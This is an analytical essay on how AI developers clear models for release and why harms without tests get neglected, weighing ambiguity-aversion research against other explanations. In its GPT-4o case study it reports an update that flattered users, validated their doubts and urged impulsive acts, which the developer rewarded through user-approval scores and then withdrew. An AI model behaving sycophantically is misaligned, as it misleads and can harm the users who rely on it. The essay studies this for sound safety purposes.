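# Unmeasured harms in AI release decisions, and whether a preference for calculable risk explains their neglect

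## How AI models are cleared for release, and what counts as an unmeasured harm

Companies that build AI models test each new model before release, and the results strongly influence the decision to release it. These tests make up the developer's evaluation suite. A typical suite covers skill at mathematics and programming, willingness to help with crimes, and ability to help someone build a weapon. No suite covers every harm that a model with millions of users might do. An unmeasured harm is one on which no test in the suite gives usable evidence. Developers can overlook such a harm entirely when they decide on a release, because they have no test result to consider.

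Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot update that has passed every test. One employee, after using it for two weeks, worries that people who consult it daily will gradually stop making decisions for themselves. The company has no test for that, and nobody on staff knows how to build one before the release. What should the company do?

The company could release the update, reasoning that a hunch should not outweigh a full set of good results. It could also wait until someone devises a test, or give the update to a small group of users and watch. Always releasing would ignore any harm that is hard to test, but always waiting would stop every release, since a thoughtful person can always name one more harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a similar problem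 for governments, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### The steps of a release decision

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model, gives a detailed account of how it clears a model for release. The process starts with a candidate, a newly trained version that the company is considering for launch. OpenAI groups the checks that follow by type, not strictly in the order they happen, but the trial with users comes only after the safety checks.

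Most of the measurement is automated. OpenAI tests the candidate model on stored sets of questions about mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, and treats the scores as a proxy (a measurable substitute) for how useful the model will be. Experienced staff also talk to the model, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that the automated tests miss.

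A separate group of safety evaluations can block a launch. In the spring of 2025, these dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health. It had tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. A company can therefore test for a harm and still give the results little weight in its release decision. In that case, the remedy is to change the company's rules, since the measurement already exists.

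OpenAI adds red teaming for its most capable models and for risky new products, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Unlike a fixed set of questions, red teamers can adapt to the model they are testing. Their findings depend heavily on who they are, what instructions they get and how many rounds they have, and Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

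The company then runs an A/B test, a small trial in which some real users get the new version. It compares the new version with the old one on approval ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These figures show whether people like the model, but not whether it does them good.

Someone must then approve the release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's periodic risk report is adequate and whether to approve deployment plans based on it. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on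 the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for outsiders to check, before release, a developer's own judgement that a risk is acceptable.

The worried employee can most naturally pursue the concern in the expert sessions and the red teaming, where people are free to look for anything. The automated tests and the user trial offer much less room for this, because someone decided in advance what they would record.

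### What a benchmark, a safety framework and a safety case contribute

Many of the automated tests are benchmarks, which give every model the same fixed set of tasks and usually score the results with a number. A company can use them to compare a new model with its previous one or with a competitor's, but a benchmark measures only what its designers thought to include. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 of them tested only for risks the designers had defined beforehand, such as biased answers or known tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. About four in five measured safety mainly by the share of trials a model passed or failed, without accounting for how bad a failure would be.

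A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which risks it tests for and which test results require safeguards or a halt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The frameworks change often. For example, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its own.

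Most frameworks concentrate on a few extreme dangers, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own. Anthropic confines its policy to catastrophic risks, meaning harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and handles other concerns through its usage rules and its research on social impact. Such a policy would be hard to apply to a chatbot that slowly weakens its users' judgement, however strong the evidence of that harm.

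A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The technique is much older than modern AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is one of several works that urge AI developers to borrow it from safety engineering, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has four parts:

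- an argument that explains why the available evidence is relevant and sufficient
- the evidence itself, with its assumptions stated
- an objective, which must concern the outcome (the system is safe enough)
- a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds.

Requiring a developer to show that a system is safe enough, and not just that it ran the best tests available, matters most for unmeasured harms. If a plausible harm has no test, the developer's argument has a gap that a careful reader can find. A list of benchmark scores can omit the same harm without exposing a gap, because it isn't an argument that the system is safe.

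### Four kinds of unmeasured harm

Yu and colleagues sort risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them. Someone deciding on a release needs to sort them slightly differently, by why the evaluation suite provides no useful information about them. There are four such reasons, and they call for different remedies.

**Untested harms** are those the developer did not test for, although a test exists or researchers know how to make one. One example is distribution shift, the tendency of a model to perform worse on data unlike its training data. Researchers have studied the problem for years and have built benchmarks for it. Yet Yu and colleagues found that only 5 of the 210 safety benchmarks covered a well-documented problem of this sort. Developers can fix this by finding the existing work and running the test, adapted where necessary, which takes time and money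 but no new science.

**Poorly proxied harms.** The suite contains a number that seems to cover the harm, but the number tracks it badly. A common example is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Yu and colleagues show what it leaves out with a simple adjustment:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how often such requests occur in real use

Anthropic's older model Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of test requests in two categories: 97.8% of those about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a large collection of real conversations, however, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and about 14 in 10,000 concerned hate or toxicity. Multiplying these frequencies by the share of test requests the model did not refuse gives roughly 1 unrefused request in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate or toxicity, a gap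 of about six times before rounding. This adjusted figure still measures how often the model answers, not how much harm follows, so it does not reflect that one answer about self-harm might do more damage than a hundred insults. A poor proxy can be more misleading than a missing test, because it makes the harm appear to have been dealt with. The developer needs a better measure or, failing that, a plain statement of what the score does not capture.

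**Unquantified harms** are harms that people foresee but cannot yet usefully quantify. The employee's worry is one example. Bengio and colleagues suggest that many small losses of individual autonomy could add up across economic and political life until they affect society as a whole. They call this highly speculative and note that researchers lack methods for detecting or measuring such aggregate effects. Researchers also disagree on what autonomy means when a person is dealing with an AI system. More testing before launch will not settle such questions in time, so whoever approves the release has to weigh the harm without a number, or release the model in a way that limits the damage if the worry proves right.

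**Unforeseen harms.** These are harms that nobody involved in the release decision has thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how a model built to work on tasks for long periods failed during limited internal use, in new ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring before restoring limited use. Someone may have imagined these failures beforehand, but the company was evidently not looking for them. Open-ended searching can find some unforeseen harms in advance, though Yu and colleagues found that only 2 of 210 benchmarks attempted it. For the rest, a developer has to rely on monitoring the model in use and being able to withdraw it.

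Harms can move between these groups. Tests for the failures that surprised OpenAI, for example, existed a little later. The sorting is also open to abuse, because a developer may find it convenient to believe that nobody can measure a harm when a test exists but would delay the launch. Before accepting that a harm can't be measured, it is worth asking who looked for a test and where.

### Risk, ambiguity and the hypothesis

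In AI policy, "risk" usually means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, whether or not anyone can estimate either. Economists often use the word more narrowly. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed, from calculation or past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to allow that. In the same year, John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability*, compared an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with an urn whose proportions nobody knows. The chance of drawing white is one half in both, but more evidence supports that figure for the first urn.

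A calculable risk is a possible loss whose probability people know or can estimate from data. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities. An unmeasured harm isn't necessarily ambiguous, because good statistics may exist that the developer never consulted. Ambiguity can also remain after a developer measures a harm, since people can't work out from a 98% refusal rate how likely a user is to come to harm.

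Knight held that a person facing one isolated case treats a measurable and an unmeasurable chance alike, and Keynes was unsure whether the amount of evidence behind a probability mattered much in practice. Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, argued in 1961 that knowing the odds matters a good deal to people, many of whom prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds even when it has no other advantage. This preference is called ambiguity aversion.

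The hypothesis is that the same preference explains why release decisions neglect unmeasured harms. The people who approve releases would be more comfortable with dangers whose size they can estimate, so they would base their decisions on those and set the others aside. But the preference could just as well have the opposite effect, because a person who dislikes unknown odds might refuse to release a model whose dangers are unknown. Nor can it explain the neglect of unforeseen harms, since people cannot deliberately avoid a risk they have not thought of. The hypothesis is most likely to hold for harms like the one the employee raised, which the decision-makers have heard about and cannot quantify.

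How to correct the neglect of unmeasured harms depends partly on whether a preference for calculable risk explains it. If the cause is how decision-makers react to missing numbers, they need a different way of weighing evidence. If a test is missing because the launch date left no time for it, starting earlier will help more than better judgement at the final meeting. Some measures could be worth adopting in either case, such as a rule that a well-argued concern can delay a launch even without a score to support it.

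## Whether the preference for known odds explains the neglect

### Ellsberg's two urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked readers to imagine two urns that each hold 100 balls, all red or black. The first urn holds 50 of each colour, but the player does not know how many of each the second holds. The player draws one ball from one of the urns and wins $100 if it has the winning colour.

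When red is the winning colour, most people choose to draw from the known urn. When black is the winning colour, most people choose the known urn again. Either answer makes sense alone, but no estimate of what the unknown urn contains can justify both. Write r for the probability that a player assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn, and b for the probability of drawing black:

- preferring the known urn when red wins implies r < 0.5
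- preferring the known urn when black wins implies b < 0.5
- every ball is red or black, so r + b = 1.

The probabilities of red and black in the unknown urn must add up to 1, so they cannot both be below one half. A player who suspects that the urn is short of red balls should want to bet on black there. The contradiction arises only if the player strictly prefers the known urn both times, since someone who thinks the urns equally good can set both probabilities at 0.5. A minority of people choose the unknown urn for both colours, which is just as inconsistent because both probabilities would have to be above one half.

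Ellsberg's better-known example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but most also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Yellow wins under either of the second pair of bets, so adding it should not change anyone's preference. People switch because they know that exactly 60 balls are black or yellow.

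Ellsberg did not think these choices were careless mistakes. Several theorists who heard the examples kept to their choices after seeing the contradiction, including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms the choices violate. Ellsberg suggested that many people act conservatively in such situations, choosing as though bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than they actually estimate, though they do not expect the worst.

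### The direction of the effect

If Ellsberg was right about this, ambiguity aversion should push a release decision in a particular direction. In the case of the employee worried about the chatbot, suppose the company's best estimate is a 1% chance that the update would seriously weaken users' judgement, but informed people would defend any figure from 0 to 5%.

Someone who neglects the harm acts as if the chance were 0. Someone neutral towards ambiguity uses the best estimate, 1%. Someone strongly averse to ambiguity acts as if the chance were 5%, the worst case. Milder aversion gives a figure in between, because Ellsberg's rule blends the best estimate with the worst case. A person who gave the two equal weight would act on 3%. Aversion to ambiguity never brings the figure below 1%, however strong it is.

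For example, suppose the harm would cause a loss of 1,000 units and delaying the release would prevent it.

| Attitude to the harm | Probability acted on | Expected loss from releasing | Choice if delay costs 20 units | Choice if delay costs 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 0% | 0 | Release | Release |
| Neutral | 1% | 10 | Release | Delay |
| Strongly ambiguity-averse | 5% | 50 | Delay | Delay |

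Neglecting a harm makes a release more likely, but ambiguity aversion has the opposite effect, which is a serious problem for the simple form of the hypothesis. Also, nobody can infer neglect from a release alone. When delay causes a loss of 20 units, a neutral manager who has weighed the harm releases the update, just as a manager who ignored it would. To identify neglect, an outside critic would need to know whether anyone had considered the harm.

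The argument assumes that the company knows how much it would lose by delaying. If a rival might launch first, that loss is ambiguous too, perhaps anywhere from 10 to 60 units. A strongly ambiguity-averse manager would then compare a loss of 50 from releasing with a loss of 60 from waiting, and release. Ambiguity aversion can favour a release in this way, but the manager has still given the harm more weight than a neutral colleague would. The larger possible loss from waiting has outweighed the harm, but the manager has not ignored it.

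A preference for unknown odds would explain the neglect better. A manager who hopes that an unknown chance of harm is low would act on a figure between 0 and 1%. Ellsberg's urns cannot show whether people have this preference when facing harms, because the bets offer possible gains but no losses.

### How people respond to unknown odds of a loss

*Ambiguity aversion is the exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) compared gains and losses in one experiment with 501 participants, each of whom faced only one kind of bet. Four groups faced either a possible gain or a possible loss of €20, with a chance of either 50% or 10%, and three others faced bets that mixed a gain with a loss.

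The experimenters used opaque bags of 100 coloured chips. For the known bet, participants could see how many chips of each colour went into the bag. For the unknown bet, an assistant had drawn the chips blindly from a much larger collection, so even the experimenters did not know the mixture. Participants each picked a colour before they learned anything about the task, so nobody could rig the bag against them. Everyone started with €20 so that they would not have to pay for a lost bet with their own money.

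Participants first chose between a bag with known odds and a bag with unknown odds. They then made a list of nine choices in which the unknown bag stayed the same while the known odds changed step by step. Where a participant switched between the bags showed how strongly they liked or disliked the unknown odds. Kocher and colleagues counted people as neutral if they switched at or next to the point where the odds matched.

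| Bet | Chose the unknown bag, whole sample | Close to neutral | Chose the unknown bag, leaving out neutral participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 38.9% | 62.9% | 15.4% of 26 people |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% | 77.5% | 64.7% of 17 people |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 57.7% | 70.2% | 71.4% of 21 people |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 28.0% of 25 people |

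The usual aversion to unknown odds appeared in the bet most like Ellsberg's, a 50% chance of a gain, but even there it was modest. Most people in every group were close to neutral, with shares ranging from 63% to 82% when the mixed bets are included.

Those who were not neutral showed what researchers call a fourfold pattern. They avoided unknown odds for moderately likely gains and unlikely losses, and preferred them for moderately likely losses and unlikely gains. The unlikely loss is the closest match to the 1% harm. Of the 25 people in that group with a clear preference, only 28.0% chose the unknown bag. The median person among those 25 would have accepted a known chance of about 15% of losing to avoid an unknown chance centred on 10%. Across the whole group, 63.0% chose the unknown bag, which would suggest a preference for unknown odds, but that figure includes people without a clear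 preference.

The two percentages differ because of the neutral participants. The figures imply that about 39 of the 48 picked the unknown bag in the direct choice. Truly indifferent people should split roughly evenly, so some of the neutral participants may have preferred the unknown odds, but too slightly to show up on a list that moved in steps of three percentage points. Such a weak preference could contribute to neglect, but it would be the opposite of the preference the hypothesis relies on.

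The fourfold pattern also suggests that companies might give too little weight to harms that are fairly likely. When a company thinks a harm is about as likely as not, people with a clear preference might favour unknown odds over known ones. The evidence for that part of the pattern comes from only 17 people, 11 of whom chose the unknown bag, so it is too weak to support a firm conclusion.

A release usually offers a likely gain and a small chance of a loss. One of the mixed bets was similar, with a 90% chance of winning €10 and a 10% chance of losing €10. In the direct choice, 58.0% of participants took the unknown bag, which was not a significant majority. On the list of nine choices, participants showed a statistically significant preference for the known odds. The same people can appear to like or dislike ambiguity depending on how the experimenter asks.

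Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018) published the work in a journal under the milder title *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*, which fits the evidence from other studies better. *Off the charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018) tested 2,939 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion for gains in every country. The aversion was much weaker for losses, but there was little sign that people preferred unknown odds. A general liking for ambiguous losses is therefore unlikely to explain why companies overlook harms.

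Other experiments support the view that neutrality is common. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve recreated Ellsberg's three-colour urn with decks of cards and varied the share of red cards to find where each person became indifferent between bets. They predicted choices best by assuming that people treat the unknown colours as equally likely. Ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect, though they had expected to study different degrees of it.

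Some people also respond too weakly to differences between probabilities. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* reports a tendency to treat uncertain events as if they were closer to fifty-fifty, which gives extreme events too much weight. This tendency would raise the 1% in the employee's worry towards 50%, so it too would make neglect less likely.

None of these experiments tested a probability as low as 1%, and none put managers in charge of a risk to millions of other people. There is also little reason to expect a person's choices in the laboratory to predict their choices in a company meeting. The best model that l'Haridon and colleagues could build from personal characteristics explained 3% of the variation between individuals. They also describe a large field experiment in India in which measured ambiguity aversion did not correlate with buying insurance. In the representative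 sample, however, people who responded weakly to probabilities were less likely to own shares or a private business. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) surveyed the experimental literature in *Ambiguity attitudes* and called the evidence on real decisions limited and the results mixed.

### Comparison, information and attention

The psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky also proposed that people dislike unknown odds mainly when they compare them with known ones, an idea they called comparative ignorance. *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005) describes one of Fox and Tversky's tests, in which 141 Stanford students said how much they would pay for a chance to win $100. Students who priced both bags offered an average of $24.34 for the one with known odds and $14.85 for the one with unknown odds. When separate groups priced one bag each, the averages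 were nearly equal, at $17.94 for the known bag and $18.42 for the unknown one.

Arlo-Costa and Helzner then ran their own study with 97 students and a $55 prize, and still found the gap. Students who began with the known bag offered $15.33 on average, against $5.42 from those who began with the unknown bag. The result was similar in a second pair of groups, and also after the researchers removed students whose answers were incoherent. Fox and Tversky had anticipated a partial reply to such findings. People who see only the unknown bag may think of a fifty-fifty bag on their own, and an experimenter cannot easily prevent this. The reply is plausible, but it makes the idea harder to test.

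On Fox and Tversky's account, people at a release meeting should dislike the unknown odds of the employee's worry most when it appears on the same page as a dozen harms with test scores. That dislike should make them more reluctant to release. If the worry is not on the page, they don't make the comparison. Comparative ignorance can therefore help explain why an omitted harm causes no alarm, but not how it came to be omitted.

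Attention may matter in a similar way. *Information gaps for risk and ambiguity* presents a model in which an uncertain bet draws a person's attention to unanswered questions, and people avoid the bet more when those questions are more unpleasant to think about. A manager could escape the discomfort by not releasing the AI model, but it would be easier to stop discussing the questions, and that would look much like neglect. The paper's model is about people deciding whether to gamble, so applying it to managers who change the subject remains a conjecture.

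Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, suggests that people may avoid the ambiguous bet in the usual urn experiment because somebody else may know what is in the urn, and it is often wise to avoid betting against a better-informed party. When Chen had other participants create the ambiguity, which removed the experimenter's advantage, people preferred the ambiguous bet. Other attempts to remove this advantage have given conflicting results. In one that Chen describes, balls fell through a board of nails to fill the containers, so that nobody controlled the contents, and most participants were still averse to ambiguity. Chen objects that the instructions had drawn attention to how unpredictable the contents were.

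If Chen is right, people's wariness of unknown odds should depend on whether someone else knows more than they do. A regulator or a customer has reason to fear that the developer is hiding something. The developer's own managers have less reason for that fear, because on a question like users' gradual loss of judgement, no one they deal with already knows the answer. They might therefore feel less of the wariness that outsiders would expect to restrain them.

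### A biological risk that tests could not settle

Anthropic's handling of biological risk is a rare public example of a developer deciding under ambiguity. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards for a model that passed a capability threshold. One set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), was aimed mainly at people with modest resources and expertise who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It led the company to develop classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

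Anthropic activated these safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results remained unclear, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Where it could not decide, the company applied the safeguards as a precaution.

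Anthropic responded to the missing answer with extra caution, as ambiguity aversion would predict, but the case does not prove that ambiguity aversion was the cause. A biological attack could be so destructive that even someone indifferent to ambiguity would want protection against a small chance of it, and Anthropic says the burden on its operations was reasonable. The company had also committed in advance to the threshold and a matching set of safeguards, so its staff had a prescribed response to consider when the tests proved inconclusive. This is also the company's own account of a decision that reflects well on it, and such an account might omit ambiguous risks that the company treated less carefully.

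Even so, the case counts against the idea that managers ignore a harm whenever its size is uncertain. Biological misuse was already on the company's list, and someone was responsible for deciding how to handle it. The employee's worry about the chatbot is not on the list, and nobody is responsible for it. The company may treat the two differently because it had decided beforehand to look for biological misuse, rather than because anyone could estimate that harm better.

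The same ambiguity had a different effect outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other developers and governments to act together, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its public case, in a political climate that already favoured competitiveness and growth. Inconclusive tests were enough to justify safeguards inside the company because it chose to err on the side of caution, while outsiders wanted stronger evidence before they would act. The same tests should have worried an ambiguity-averse outsider, so the burden of proof seems likelier to explain the different responses.

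### Narrower versions of the hypothesis

The hypothesis could still be right if the preference for known odds affects which tests a developer builds, rather than the final judgement about a harm. Suppose an evaluation team can build only one new test. Another test of dangerous requests has a 50% chance of revealing a fault that the company can fix. Nobody can say how likely a test of users' dependence on the chatbot is to give a useful result. This is close to Ellsberg's original choice, because the uncertain outcome is now a gain. A team that dislikes unknown odds will build the test of dangerous requests, and the people at the release meeting will have no data on dependence.

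This version predicts the right direction, and it relies on the kind of bet for which ambiguity aversion is best established. It would work less well for speculative research. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, participants offered a 10% chance of a gain leaned towards the unknown odds, so a team that thought any new test was unlikely to succeed might prefer an unfamiliar one. More importantly, the experiments involve bags of chips, and evaluation teams have other reasons to repeat familiar tests. A repeated test costs less and allows comparison with earlier models. Most safety benchmarks cover only risks defined in advance, which is as consistent with a tight budget as it is with ambiguity aversion.

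Managers may instead prefer arguments they feel competent to defend. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, proposed that people are happy to bet on vague odds in subjects they know well, but avoid such bets where they feel ignorant. In one experiment, students who knew much more about football than politics, or the reverse, predicted events in both fields. They then ranked three bets with the same stated chance of winning: their prediction in the strong field, their prediction in the weak field and a lottery. On average, they ranked the strong field first, the lottery second and the weak field last. Both kinds of prediction had vague odds, so a general dislike of ambiguity cannot explain the ranking.

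The students were overconfident, so their preference reduced their chances of winning. Bets in their strong field would have won 60% of the time, against 69% for the lottery. In another experiment, people paid an average of $7.12 for bets on familiar facts and $5.96 for bets on unfamiliar ones, a premium of nearly 20%, although the expected value was the same. Ambiguity aversion still plays a role. Moore and colleagues (2010) reported three experiments that separated ambiguity from competence and found that each had its own effect.

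How a preference for known odds affects a release decision depends on what the manager is betting on. If the bet is the release itself, a manager who feels ignorant about human autonomy should hesitate to go ahead. If the bet is the argument the manager makes to colleagues, the same ignorance discourages the manager from objecting, because asking for a delay over a psychological harm means staking one's reputation on an unfamiliar subject, while the results of a cybersecurity test are easy to discuss. On this second reading, managers should still consider a harm without a number if it falls within their expertise. Quantification fixation, the habit of giving extra weight to information expressed as numbers, would not predict that exception.

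Feeling competent could also lead to neglect more directly. Heath and Tversky cite research on senior managers who regularly back very uncertain ventures but reject any comparison between business and gambling. Managers who trust their own skill may be comfortable with unknown odds. Similarly, a developer that has released many models without disaster might release another because it feels it understands its products, though the students' results suggest how misplaced such confidence can be. This would explain some neglect, but through a willingness to accept ambiguity, which is nearly the opposite of the hypothesized preference for known odds.

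The preference might instead be for errors that are easy to excuse. Heath and Tversky thought that credit and blame were probably the main reason for the competence effect. An expert who loses a bet can call the result an upset, while a novice who loses looks ignorant. A manager who releases a model after it has passed every test can likewise point to the tests if something goes wrong. A manager who delays the launch over a hunch has no such defence, and if the delay prevents harm, nobody can see that the decision was right.

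Heath and Tversky cite an experiment by Curley, Yates and Abrams in which people avoided the unknown box more strongly when they expected others to see its contents afterwards. This is some evidence that embarrassment plays a role, but it does not settle which choice a manager would find more embarrassing. If the employee had put the worry in writing before the launch, releasing the update could become the harder choice to excuse. The blame version therefore predicts that a written warning should carry more weight than the same warning given in conversation, even though both give the same information about the odds. A company could test this prediction if it kept a record of both kinds of warning.

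## Other explanations, tested on the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had done well in its tests but that some of its staff distrusted. The company withdrew it within days. The decision to release it was similar to the choice in the example of the worried employee, and both OpenAI and journalists have described it in detail, so it is a good case for comparing ambiguity aversion with other explanations.

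Four other explanations are plausible. Decision-makers may give too much weight to whatever has a number, or they may overlook a harm that nobody put on the list of risks. Commercial pressure may push them towards release. Developers may also start with the harms that are easiest to test and never test the rest. Commercial pressure and ease of testing could explain the neglect even if nobody were biased.

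### The launch and withdrawal of the update

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT at the time, and the update made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The way OpenAI trained the update was part of the cause. To train an update like this, a developer has the model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The company believes that the new score and several other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

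Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users. A version that staff called HH did best because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

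OpenAI's stored tests generally looked good too, including those of the model's behaviour. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that flattered ordinary ones. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process.

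Some expert testers who had talked to the model warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against a full set of good results, and it launched the update because the trial users had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

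The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. The difference matters because a named harm, even without a number, is much harder to overlook than a vague sense that something is wrong.

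### The extra weight of numbers

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that at OpenAI "performance metrics won out over vibes". Quantification fixation would produce that result.

The best evidence for it comes from *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024), which reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people. Participants usually chose between two options, each better in one respect, and the researchers randomly varied which respect they described with a number.

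In the most informative experiment, 2,000 people imagined choosing which of two software engineers to promote. One engineer was more likely to advance through the company (95% against 80%) but less likely to stay (70% against 90%). Some participants saw these chances as numbers and others as words such as "almost certain". The researchers told everyone which number each phrase stood for.

| Chance of advancing | Chance of staying | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
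|---|---|---|
| Number | Words | 44.2% |
| Words | Words | 32.7% |
| Number | Number | 27.9% |
| Words | Number | 21.8% |

People's choices did not differ significantly between describing both features in words and describing both in numbers, but they shifted when only one feature had a number. Putting a number on advancement alone raised the share choosing the engineer more likely to advance by 11.5 percentage points compared with using words for both features, and by 16.3 points compared with using numbers for both.

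The evidence at a release meeting is often lopsided. At OpenAI, the case for the GPT-4o update included approval ratings and return rates, while the case against it consisted of a few people's impressions.

Ambiguity aversion cannot fully explain the result. Participants knew that "almost certain" meant 95%, so they were no more uncertain with the words than with the number. Chang and colleagues accept that a dislike of vague descriptions may contribute in other settings. They also found that people can give extra weight to numbers even when the numbers are imprecise. In one experiment, people chose between two candidates for an internship, one with a better grade in calculus and the other with a better grade in management. When the management grades appeared as ranges, such as 93–97%, and the calculus grades as letters, 83.8% chose the candidate with the better management grade. When the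 formats were swapped, 68.9% did.

The effect also persisted when participants had money at stake. In a hiring task, 1,000 people chose a worker and earned five cents for each trivia question the worker answered correctly. They saw the candidates' scores in a maths game and in a game about judging angles, one as a number and the other as a bar. When the maths score was shown as a number, 66.5% of participants chose the candidate who was better at maths, compared with 54.5% when the angles score was shown as a number. Maths scores predicted trivia performance better, so participants who saw the angles score as a number earned 6% less.

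Chang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to how easily people can compare numbers. They tested this by asking participants to choose between two public projects, one more beneficial and the other more efficient. With round scores such as 75/100, 84.1% chose the more beneficial project when benefit was expressed as a number, compared with 75.0% when efficiency was. With awkward scores such as 51/68, 72.7% and 78.4% chose it, so the advantage of having a number disappeared.

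People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible to the effect, but actual skill with numbers made no detectable difference. This gives some reason to expect the effect at AI companies, which employ many people who work with numbers every day, though Chang and colleagues did not study such people.

Most participants were members of the public answering surveys that took a few minutes, often for 32 cents. Managers at a release meeting have more time, know more about the subject and can argue with each other. The researchers also suggest that the effect might reverse in moral decisions, where some people find it distasteful to use numbers. Perhaps most importantly, the feature without a number was always on the screen, shown in words or pictures. The experiments are therefore much more relevant to the testers' complaint about GPT-4o, which the company knew about and overruled,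 than to a harm that nobody mentions.

### Harms missing from the list

An older experiment deals with that situation more directly. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe their 1978 study of fault trees, which are diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes. Students looked at a tree of reasons a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch would cause.

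Two more groups of students saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the remaining categories probably did not cover every possibility. If these students had allowed for what was missing, they would have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems".

| Group | Branches removed | Share that "other" should have received | Share it received |
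|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

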